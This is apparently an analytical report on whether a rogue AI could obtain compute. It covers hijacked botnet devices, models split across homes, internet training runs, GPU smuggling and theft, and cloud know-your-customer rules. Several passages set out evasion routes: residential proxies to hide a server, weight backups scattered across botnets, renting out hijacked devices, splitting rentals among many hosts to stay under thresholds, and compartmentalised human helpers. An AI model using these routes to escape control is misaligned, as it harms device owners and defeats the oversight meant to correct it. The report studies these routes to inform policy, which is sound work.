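The largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs is BADBOX 2.0. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports that it includes more than 10 million devices, all running versions of Android without Google's security protections. Google's court complaint lists TV boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems, according to TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet*. Android Authority (2025) reports that many of the devices already carried the malware when their owners bought them.

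Kimwolf is smaller. The Chinese security firm XLab counted 1.8 million Android TVs, set-top boxes and tablets in it (The Hacker News, 2025), and a few weeks later Krebs on Security (2026) put it at over two million devices. In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026), including video recorders, webcams, routers and TV boxes (CyberScoop).

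Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a botnet of only eight hijacked PCs, all at a dental clinic. Its operator ran it in spring 2026 by giving instructions to Google's Gemini. The model ran on Google's equipment, so the PCs gave the operator access to the clinic's files but no compute for the AI.

The big botnets' one strength is the amount of traffic they can send. The Aisuru botnet once flooded a target with 29.7 terabits a second for 69 seconds, a record at the time. If a million devices took part, each sent only about 30 megabits a second. Each device could send its traffic independently, whereas devices that split a model between them have to wait for one another at every token.

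### Which devices could hold a model alone

As with GPUs, a device's memory limits the size of the model it can run, and its memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text. The figures below are rough values for common devices. The speeds are upper limits for one agent, and a device with a weak processor may not reach them.

| Device | Memory | Memory speed | Plausible model at 4 bits | Most tokens per second |
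|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router or camera | under 1 GB | a few GB/s | none of any use | – |
| TV box | 1–4 GB | 5–15 GB/s | 1 billion parameters (0.5 GB) | 10–30 |
| Phone | 6–12 GB | 30–70 GB/s | 4 billion (2 GB) | 15–35 |
| Office PC | 8–16 GB | 40–80 GB/s | 14 billion (7 GB), with 16 GB of memory | 6–11 |
| Gaming PC | 8–24 GB on the graphics card | 250–1,000 GB/s | 27 billion (13.5 GB), on a 24 GB card | about 70 |

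Upload speed depends more on the home's connection than on the device. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the typical consumer speed at about 60 megabits per second.

A gaming PC with a 24 GB graphics card could run the Qwen model that copied itself most often among the open-weight models in the Palisade tests. An office PC with 16 GB of memory could hold a 14-billion-parameter model, the smallest that copied itself in the Fudan tests, but the model would be very slow as an agent, because agents read far more than they write and reading takes a lot of arithmetic. An office processor might read 10 to 20 tokens a second with a model of this size, so a 10,000-token log file would take 8 to 17 minutes.

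A TV box could run a model that answers simple questions, but probably not one that could carry out a long task. Ten million boxes with 2 GB each have as much total memory as 250,000 80 GB A100s, but the boxes' own software uses much of it, and what is left on each box is too little to hold a capable model.

### One model across forty homes

Several devices can share a model that none of them could hold alone if they divide its layers between them, like the 20 servers in the earlier example. Suppose 40 gaming PCs, each with a 24 GB card, share a trillion-parameter model that takes up 575 GB at 4 bits. The time to produce one token is then the sum, over all 40 devices, of:

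computing time + network delay + data sent ÷ upload speed

If each hop from one home to the next adds 50 milliseconds, the delays alone add up to 2 seconds per token. The amount of data hardly matters for a single agent, because each upload takes about a millisecond at about 7 KB per token, the figure used earlier for DeepSeek's model. With 2 seconds of delay per token, the agent writes about 22 words a minute. If it writes 300 tokens before each of 100 actions, the writing alone takes almost 17 hours.

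Batching, or serving many agents at once, raises total output because each PC in the chain can work on a different agent's token. A thousand agents would together write 500 tokens a second, but each would still wait 2 seconds for one token before it could start the next.

A 60-megabit upload could carry about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 2,000 agents, but the PCs would run out of memory long before reaching that number. After storing the weights, they have about 385 GB left on their graphics cards, which is room for 64 agents if each has a 100,000-token record that takes 6 GB. Together, those agents would write about 32 tokens a second. Moving some of the records into the PCs' ordinary memory might triple the number of agents. But if each of the 40 PCs ran its own copy of the 27-billion-parameter model instead, they could together write more than 2,500 tokens a second, so the slower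 arrangement would make sense only if the AI badly needed the larger model's ability.

The delay depends on how far apart the machines are and how many share the model. *DeServe* (2025) gives about 60 milliseconds for a packet to cross the United States, and reports that splitting a model between machines that far apart cut total output by 58%. At 10 milliseconds per hop, the chain of 40 would need 0.4 seconds per token. A few good PCs can usefully share a medium-sized model. Four gaming PCs could hold the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model and write about five tokens a second, even with 50-millisecond hops. A chain of TV boxes would do far worse. With half a gigabyte free on each, it would take 27 boxes to hold the 27-billion-parameter model, and each token would take nearly 3 seconds because the boxes' memory is slow as well.

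Measurements are consistent with this, although most come from better equipment than a botnet would have. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model split between three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, each with an RTX 5090, one of the fastest gaming cards. Sending data between the machines took 57% of the total time, compared with 18% when they were in one data centre. *Parallax* (2025) tested its "decentralized environment" on seven gaming cards that were all in data centres, with a network delay of about 10 milliseconds between them.

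Adding devices to a network does not always add compute, and Chen and colleagues' software leaves out any machine whose slow connection or weak GPU would reduce the total output. They also tried to get more than one token from each trip through the chain by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check all the guesses in one pass. This can speed up a single agent, but over home connections the time spent sending data for wrong guesses can cancel the gain, so they had to train a filter to discard unpromising guesses before sending them.

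### When a device drops out

If one PC in a chain shuts down, the model stops until another takes its place. The replacement needs the same layers, which in the 40-PC example are about 14 GB and take half an hour to send over a 60-megabit-per-second upload connection. In practice, the AI would have to keep spare PCs with the layers already loaded. With two spares for every position, the chain of 40 needs 120 PCs.

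The PC that shut down also held part of every agent's record. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to recover the missing part. Its system, Petals, runs large models on volunteers' machines and keeps a second copy of everything sent to each machine. If a machine disappears, Petals sends the copied inputs to a replacement, which recomputes the missing part. For one agent with a 100,000-token record, this means uploading about 700 MB, which takes about a minute and a half at 60 megabits per second. For all 64 agents, it takes about 100 minutes if the copies are in a single home, and less if they are spread over several.

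How often this would happen depends on how long people leave their machines on. In 2026, the company Pluralis ran a training project over the internet with about 60 volunteer machines connected at a time. Machines left 607 times in five weeks, so the average stay was about three and a half days. A chain of 40 machines as reliable as these would break about every two hours. Hijacked home PCs would probably be much less reliable, since their owners turn them off at night. If each stayed on for eight hours at a time, the chain would break every 12 minutes, after each agent had written about 270 words.

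### Training over the internet

Ordinary training is much harder than inference to spread across homes, because each site usually trains its own copy of the model on different text and has to exchange corrections with the others after every step. Epoch AI calculates that for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, each exchange would take eight days over 60-megabit-per-second connections, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

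Researchers have found ways for sites training a model together to communicate much less. Each site can train alone for many steps and then send only the total change in its parameters. It can also round the changes to fewer bits and send only the largest, saving the rest for later rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind that shrank the data sent by a factor of more than 146. With 20 sites, the machines trained for 20 minutes and then needed only 70 seconds to exchange results.

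Training copies of a model separately is less efficient, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need about six times as much compute for the same result.

These are the main runs with known hardware:

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Total FLOP |
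|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | about 17 sites at a time, each with at least eight B200s | about 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | about 60 contributors' machines at a time, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, and 44 of Pluralis's own | 3.1 × 10²² |

The Covenant figure is an estimate based on the model's size and the 1.1 trillion tokens it was trained on. The training run was open to anyone with a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its success doesn't show whether home devices could do the same work. The finished model scored about as well on general tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

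Pluralis-8B comes closest to a test of home devices. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model into seven stages, so that each machine had to hold only some of the layers. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part. Of these, 55% had gaming cards, and most of the others had workstation cards. However, Pluralis accepted only machines with at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download connection. Half had about 500 GB of ordinary memory or more, far more than a normal gaming PC has, so many were probably servers in laboratories or data centres. Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the total computing power, and averaged the contributors' results.

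The run was a technical success, reaching 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. But one rented server with eight H100s could do the same amount of arithmetic in under four months for about $64,000. A rogue AI with that much money would have little reason to assemble and manage hundreds of hijacked gaming PCs.

The largest training runs of 2026 used, at a guess, 10²⁷ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a two-thousandth of that, and Pluralis-8B about a thirty-thousandth. Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet training runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs, but it thinks internet runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.4 billion billion operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would come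 to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. But Folding@home's volunteers chose to take part, unlike the owners of devices in a botnet, and their machines rarely had to communicate with each other.

Some companies are reportedly training one model across several data centres. This differs from training on a botnet because the companies own all the machines and can connect them with fast links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also distinguishes it from community training over the internet.

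Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because most of the work is inference. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run described by Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped generate a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts at problems, and a smaller group used those attempts to update the model's weights. The machines that generate attempts don't need to exchange weight updates with one another, and they can use weights that are a few updates old. A rogue AI with several hundred hijacked gaming PCs could perhaps improve a small model this way, but it would still need a reliable server to update the weights.

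### What weak devices are good for

Criminals who hijack TV boxes and routers mostly use them for their internet connections. A hijacked box can act as a relay, or "residential proxy", which passes on somebody else's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home. Both Kimwolf and BADBOX 2.0 have used devices this way. An AI running on a GPU server elsewhere could use relays to hide the server's location from the websites and services it contacts, but the relays would not hide its activity from the company that hosts the server.

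The devices could also store a backup of the AI. The 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would split into 135 pieces of 100 MB. Storing ten copies of each piece, one per device, would take 1,350 devices. Even if a third of the devices disappeared at random, the chance of losing every copy of at least one piece would be about 0.2%. A trillion-parameter model would need about 57,500 devices, or 3% of Kimwolf. A backup would be most useful for weights that nobody has published or that the AI has retrained, since anyone can download the original weights of an open-weight model again. A stored copy can't do anything until someone, or another copy of the AI, loads it onto a suitable GPU.

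Weak devices may contribute most to an AI's compute if it rents them out and uses the income to rent better machines. Botnet operators make money by renting out devices for relays, advertising fraud and attacks on accounts, according to Zach Edwards of the security firm Infoblox, quoted by CyberScoop. An AI with 1.8 million devices could cover the $1,200 a month for an agent on a rented A100 by earning less than a tenth of a cent per device. It would have to find customers, though, and most of them would be criminals, who might report, cheat or rob it.

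### What an owner would notice

The owner of a gaming PC could notice a model running on it in several ways. A 24 GB card under full load draws around 350 watts, so running it all month would add about 250 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $40 at typical US prices, to the electricity bill. The fans would be loud and the room warm. The weights would also fill more than half of the card's memory, so games might stutter or fail to start, and the system's activity monitor would show a busy GPU. A program that ran only while the owner was away would be less obvious, but it would get fewer hours of work from the machine.

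An office PC would become sluggish, because a 14-billion-parameter model takes up almost half of its 16 GB of memory and keeps the processor busy. A phone would get hot and run down its battery. Relaying traffic or storing a 100 MB file takes very little power or memory, so the owner of a TV box may notice nothing unless the relay slows the home's internet connection.

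## Could an AI run on hardware bought in secret or stolen?

An AI that owned its machines would have no host who could close its account or inspect what it was running. But it would need somewhere to put them, with electricity, cooling and an internet connection, and people to unpack servers and replace failed parts. With a few willing helpers, a rogue AI could plausibly run on a small number of its own GPUs. The evidence on larger purchases comes from people who smuggled AI chips into China. There is no public case of an AI buying or stealing its own hardware, whether or not it was told to.

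### Buying compared with renting

The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a criminal case involving an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. If each server held eight H100s, renting one would cost about $17,000 a month at late-2026 prices, while an owner would pay about $1,500 a month for electricity. Buying would therefore become cheaper than renting only after about 18 months.

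An AI that expected someone to find it within a year would therefore save money by renting. Buying gaming cards pays off sooner. If a second-hand card with 24 GB of memory cost $1,000, buying it would become cheaper than renting one at 17 cents an hour after about a year, counting the buyer's electricity.

An AI that owned its server would still have to trust whoever looked after it, because that person or company would have much the same access to the server as a cloud company would. The AI could solve most of the practical problems by using a data centre that rents out space, power and cooling to people who bring their own machines. The operator could still cut the power, but would have less reason than a cloud company to ask what the machines were doing.

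### Ten kilowatts in a house or an office

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. The GPUs use up to 700 watts each, or 5.6 kilowatts together, and the processors, memory and fans use most of the rest. In a 30-day month, the server uses:

10 kW × 720 hours = 7,200 kilowatt-hours

An average American home uses around 900 kilowatt-hours a month, so the server needs as much electricity as eight homes. Many American houses could still supply it. A 200-amp connection at 240 volts can carry 48 kilowatts in principle, and some home chargers for electric cars draw about 10 kilowatts. Unlike a car charger, which usually runs for a few hours, the server would run all the time.

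Cooling is harder, because nearly all of the 10 kilowatts turns into heat. Removing that heat takes about as much cooling as a whole-house air conditioner provides, which uses around 3 more kilowatts. Together, the hardware and cooling would use about 9,400 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $1,500 at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Everyone in the house would hear the fans, and the electricity company would see a bill ten times the usual size.

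An office is a better place for the server. A 1,000-square-metre office might use 15 kilowatts on average, so the server and its cooling would nearly double its electricity bill. However, many offices already have a cooled server room, and a company that works on AI has an obvious reason to own GPUs.

A smaller AI would be much easier to house. Four gaming cards, enough to run the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits, draw about 1.4 kilowatts, similar to an electric heater. But the hundred servers needed for a thousand agents would draw 1.3 megawatts with cooling, as much as about 1,000 homes, and would need a data centre or a hundred separate offices. Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in racks of 72 that draw about 120 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so an ordinary office could not house one.

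An ordinary internet connection would be enough for a single server, because the agents mostly send and receive text. Even a trillion-parameter model would download in about two and a half hours at 500 megabits per second.

The server would also need occasional repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have such a fault about once every 500 days, and a hundred of these servers would have one about every five days. A restart fixes some faults, but others need a person with spare parts. Nvidia has said it supports only authorised products, which may be partly why it called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically" in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*.

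### Could anyone keep every GPU out of reach?

In the 2024 debate under Segerie's post, one participant argued that nobody could realistically prevent a rogue AI from getting at least some GPUs. Large numbers of untracked gaming and data-centre GPUs are spread around the world. An AI could recruit people to buy cards in shops, take deliveries as intermediaries, or set up fake AI companies to place orders. If the United States and its allies began confiscating gaming cards, some other countries would probably have looser rules.

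The participant expected the AI to find data centre operators in many parts of the world who ask few questions. If governments blocked that route too, the AI could put its machines in ordinary offices, since each machine needs fairly little power. The participant did not think any of this required superhuman ability.

This argument is hard to rebut for a small deployment. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs only eight H100-equivalents, and 12 to 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025. A control that kept 99.99% of them away from rogue AIs would still leave more than 1,000. But the participant also thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and that rogue AIs would have a harder time as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. The argument therefore mostly concerns whether a rogue AI could exist on its own hardware, not whether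 it could grow there.

### How many chips smugglers have obtained

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still supplied Chinese buyers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) expected them to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. CNAS (2025) later gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

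Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper uses two methods. The first adds up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gives a median of 700,000.

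The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute. Obtaining that much took a large market with many buyers and sellers and a whole country's demand, so one rogue AI is unlikely to match it.

US prosecutors have brought several large cases since 2025:

| Case | Hardware | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of H100s and H200s bought or ordered; 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
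| Four men, shipments from Alabama | 400 A100s | Charged in November 2025 |
| Super Micro associates | $2.5 billion of servers, with about 80,000 chips | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Earthmade, California | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Thailand plot | 750 servers sought for $170 million | Three people charged; no GPUs from Nvidia |

The chip counts come from Epoch AI. Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations. The methods were similar. A company in the United States or another country outside China posed as the final customer, and the goods then travelled on with false paperwork. Fortune (2025) reports that the chips in the Alabama case went through Malaysia and Thailand.

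In the largest scheme, a co-founder of the server maker and a manager in its Taiwan office allegedly steered orders through a company in Southeast Asia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The department alleges that they and a broker then set out thousands of non-working replica servers to fool inspectors, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

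### How the schemes came to light

Sellers stopped the Thailand plot. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal investigators, and Nvidia says in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the buyers failed its checks. Large orders can also attract attention. Epoch AI mentions a $120 million order so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation in person.

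In the other cases, much of the evidence came from the people involved. An undercover agent watched workers put false labels on Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors cite bank records and an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China. Surveillance cameras filmed the Super Micro broker preparing the replicas. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The co-founder denies the charges. The agreement's terms are not public, but such agreements often involve testifying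 against others.

A rogue AI would face the same danger from its helpers, any of whom might talk, steal from it or make a mistake. If, for illustration, each helper has a 5% chance per year of giving the operation away, and everyone knows about all of it, the operation has a 95% chance of lasting a year with one helper, 36% with 20, and less than 1% with 100. The AI could limit the damage by telling each helper about only one site, although the remaining sites might not survive.

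These cases don't show how often helpers talk, because successful schemes leave no court records. Epoch AI assumes in its model that journalists and authorities have detected about a quarter of smuggled compute, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The central figure is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even the exposed schemes often lasted a long time. Hao Global bought chips for about seven months, and the Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges.

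### A buyer without a state or a company

The most obvious difference between these smugglers and a rogue AI is money. Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", a US attorney says in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), but it received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China. The Wire China describes one order, for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at $55.6 million. The deposit was $1.5 million, the same amount that a Chinese-linked firm had sent Hao Global two days earlier. The H100s alone would be enough to run a thousand agents. An AI whose only income was freelance work could not have paid even the deposit, but one that had stolen from a cryptocurrency exchange could have.

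The smugglers' customers also had somewhere safe to use the chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so a buyer there does not have to hide from the local police. When US investigators expose a scheme, they usually cannot retrieve chips that already arrived there. A rogue AI would have no such protection unless a government tolerated it, and an informant could lead police to the machines.

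In other ways, the AI would have an easier task than smugglers, because it needs far fewer chips and they don't have to cross a controlled border. A front company in the United States can legally buy one H100 server for $281,000, a much smaller order than the ones that prompted inspections. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a student with only six A100s, which could run six copies of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

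Governments and manufacturers can make larger purchases harder. In November 2026 the United States announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Several of the smuggling routes ran through these countries. Manufacturers can also act without waiting for a court. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips, in June 2025. Prosecutors had still not announced charges when The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* appeared in late November 2026.

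Such measures work best on new chips, because only a few companies make and assemble them. They are much less effective for the millions of GPUs already sold, which owners can resell. A rogue AI might therefore have to rely on older hardware, which would limit its growth more than its ability to keep running.

### Stolen chips

The best-known thefts of GPUs involve gaming cards. In December 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI reported the theft of about 220 RTX 3090s, worth around $340,000, from a factory in China. In October 2021, thieves took a shipment of the American company EVGA's cards from a truck in California. Each of the stolen MSI cards could have run one copy of the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Renting the same number of cards would cost about $27,000 a month at late-2026 prices.

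Both thefts happened during a shortage, when stolen cards were easy to sell. Data-centre servers are worth much more but are harder to steal, since one with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and usually stands in a guarded building. It would be easier to steal them from warehouses or lorries, as thieves did with the gaming cards.

A manufacturer can sometimes recognise a stolen card by its serial number. EVGA said it would refuse to register or repair the cards from the truck. But this only works if somebody reads the number or sends it to the manufacturer, and a machine can run an open-weight model without contacting Nvidia or the card's maker. Serial numbers can also mislead inspectors. In testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, cited a finding that smugglers had copied the numbers of missing servers onto other servers before inspections.

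Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches, so it could not disable a stolen one remotely. Location checks built into chips might help find stolen GPUs. Without them, the police would probably have to trace a stolen GPU through the thieves and dealers who handled it. An AI could avoid much of the risk of being traced this way by having someone buy ordinary second-hand GPUs, because the previous owners would not be looking for them.

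## Would know-your-customer rules keep a rogue AI out of the cloud?

As of December 2026, no US law requires cloud companies to identify all their customers. The existing rules and the main proposals mostly concern Chinese companies and very large training runs, so they would hardly affect a rogue AI that rented one GPU server. An identity check on every GPU rental would be a real obstacle to an AI acting alone, but a much smaller one to an AI with a human helper or a stolen account.

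### Egan and Heim's scheme

Know-your-customer rules come from banking. US banks have to establish who their customers are and who owns the companies that open accounts, watch how customers use the accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out compute. The scheme was meant to let the US government know who was building the most capable models and stop customers linked to the Chinese military from renting chips they could not legally buy.

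The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The provider multiplies the hours a customer has used its chips by the chips' speed to get a running total of operations. It already records the hours for billing.
2. When the total nears a threshold set by the government (at 50% and 80% of it, for example), the provider gets a warning and starts an identity check.
3. The customer supplies its company registration, its directors, and the names, addresses and identity numbers of the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. The provider checks these against government registers and asks what the compute is for.
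4. If the customer has not passed the check by the time it reaches the threshold, the provider cuts it off.
5. The provider keeps records of whom it served and refused, and reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile.

A high-risk customer might be on a sanctions list, have unclear funding, or want far more compute than today's leading models need. Unclear funding is the sign most likely to fit a rogue AI that pays with stolen cryptocurrency.

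Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of developers had reached. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, and might lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with capable models.

Egan and Heim mention rogue AI only in a footnote, where they imagine a model that spreads like a computer worm and looks for more compute, and say that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But their scheme doesn't cover inference, which is mostly what a rogue AI would need compute for.

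### Five thousand times below the threshold

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and there are about 2.59 million seconds in 30 days. A server with eight H100s at full speed therefore performs:

8 × 990 trillion × 2.59 million ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations, about 5,000 times as much. The server would take around 400 years to reach that threshold and almost 90 years to match the computing used to train GPT-4.

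If a thousand agents ran on 800 H100s at one host, they would pass the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 in about ten and a half months, and 10²⁶ operations in about four years. The host would probably question a customer that size much earlier, and Egan and Heim note that cloud companies may already check that such customers can pay.

If the AI split the order among a hundred hosts, each would see one server and an amount of computing thousands of times below the threshold. Some bank customers have tried the same thing. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so these customers split their money into smaller amounts, which is now a crime called structuring. Splitting a training run is awkward because, as Egan and Heim expected, developers would want their chips in one large, well-connected cluster, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to be connected.

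To catch structuring, Egan and Heim suggested that cloud companies compare their customer lists. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. This would expose a customer who used the same name at many companies, but not one who used a different name at each.

Lowering the threshold would not help much with small deployments. One A100 does at most about 8 × 10²⁰ operations in a month, so an agent using one would take about five weeks to reach a threshold of 10²¹. By then it could have moved to another account. To stop it, hosts would have to check customers before they start using the hardware.

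Egan and Heim opposed a threshold low enough to cover all AI models, because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. However, they suggested combining their scheme with a light check on every cloud customer. The US government had been working on a similar check since 2021.

### US law in December 2026

In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, responded three years later with a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

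*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI laws, sets no minimum size for the services it covers, which include ordinary virtual servers and even free trials. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a host would have to verify the customer's identity and record a name, address, email, phone number and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet. The host would also have to log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account, and keep all these records for two years after the account closed.

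American customers would be exempt, but a host can't know who is foreign without checking everyone. The draft therefore requires "reasonable due diligence" on customers who claim to be American. The draft defines a customer as an individual or an organisation, so it has no category for a program that rents a server on its own behalf.

Hosts would also have to report within 15 days any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to training a large model useful for cyberattacks. The draft left the technical definition of such a model to later rules. The reporting requirement came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rest on a 2021 Trump order.

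Comments on the draft closed on 29 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the security concerns behind the draft. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that hosts should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models when deciding what to report. That would spare hosts from inspecting customers' private work, but a rogue AI would have no reason to tell the truth about its model.

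The draft seems to have been neither finalised nor formally withdrawn. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a narrower bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) that would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign entities are using US data centres to train AI models.

US law attaches some identity checks to chip exports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the conditions for licences to export certain chips. One condition for sales to China is that the company receiving the chips uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

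A further rule has applied since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

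The limit's unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits used for each number. An H100 has a value of about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750. One server with eight H100s uses about 1% of the limit. Running the server for longer doesn't bring it closer to the limit, which applies to speed rather than total computation.

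The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for finding out who a data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

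BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

That bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips as it regulates their export. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version, U.S. Congress' *S. 3519* (2025), a month earlier. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November that the Senate had still not passed the Act. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it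 before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Act would only give BIS a power, and BIS would still have to use it. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites JPMorgan's view that implementing it could mean requiring Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licences. Even then, the purpose would be to find Chinese customers, not a rogue AI posing as a small Canadian company.

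### Rules elsewhere

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It does not require cloud companies to identify their customers, and UK law does not appear to either.

China and India are stricter. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide internet access and similar services to check users' real identities, and Chinese cloud companies ask customers who rent servers in the mainland to verify their real names. In India, a 2022 order from the national cybersecurity agency requires data centres, cloud companies and VPN services, which relay customers' internet traffic, to record customers' verified names and addresses and their reasons for renting. They must keep these records for at least five years. These checks apply to servers of any size, so they would affect a rogue AI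 more than any rule now in force in the United States.

### Five ways of renting a server

The rules would work very differently depending on how the AI rented its machines:

| Case | Threshold at GPT-4's level | US draft of 2024 | US chip rule of November 2026 | Identity check on every GPU rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
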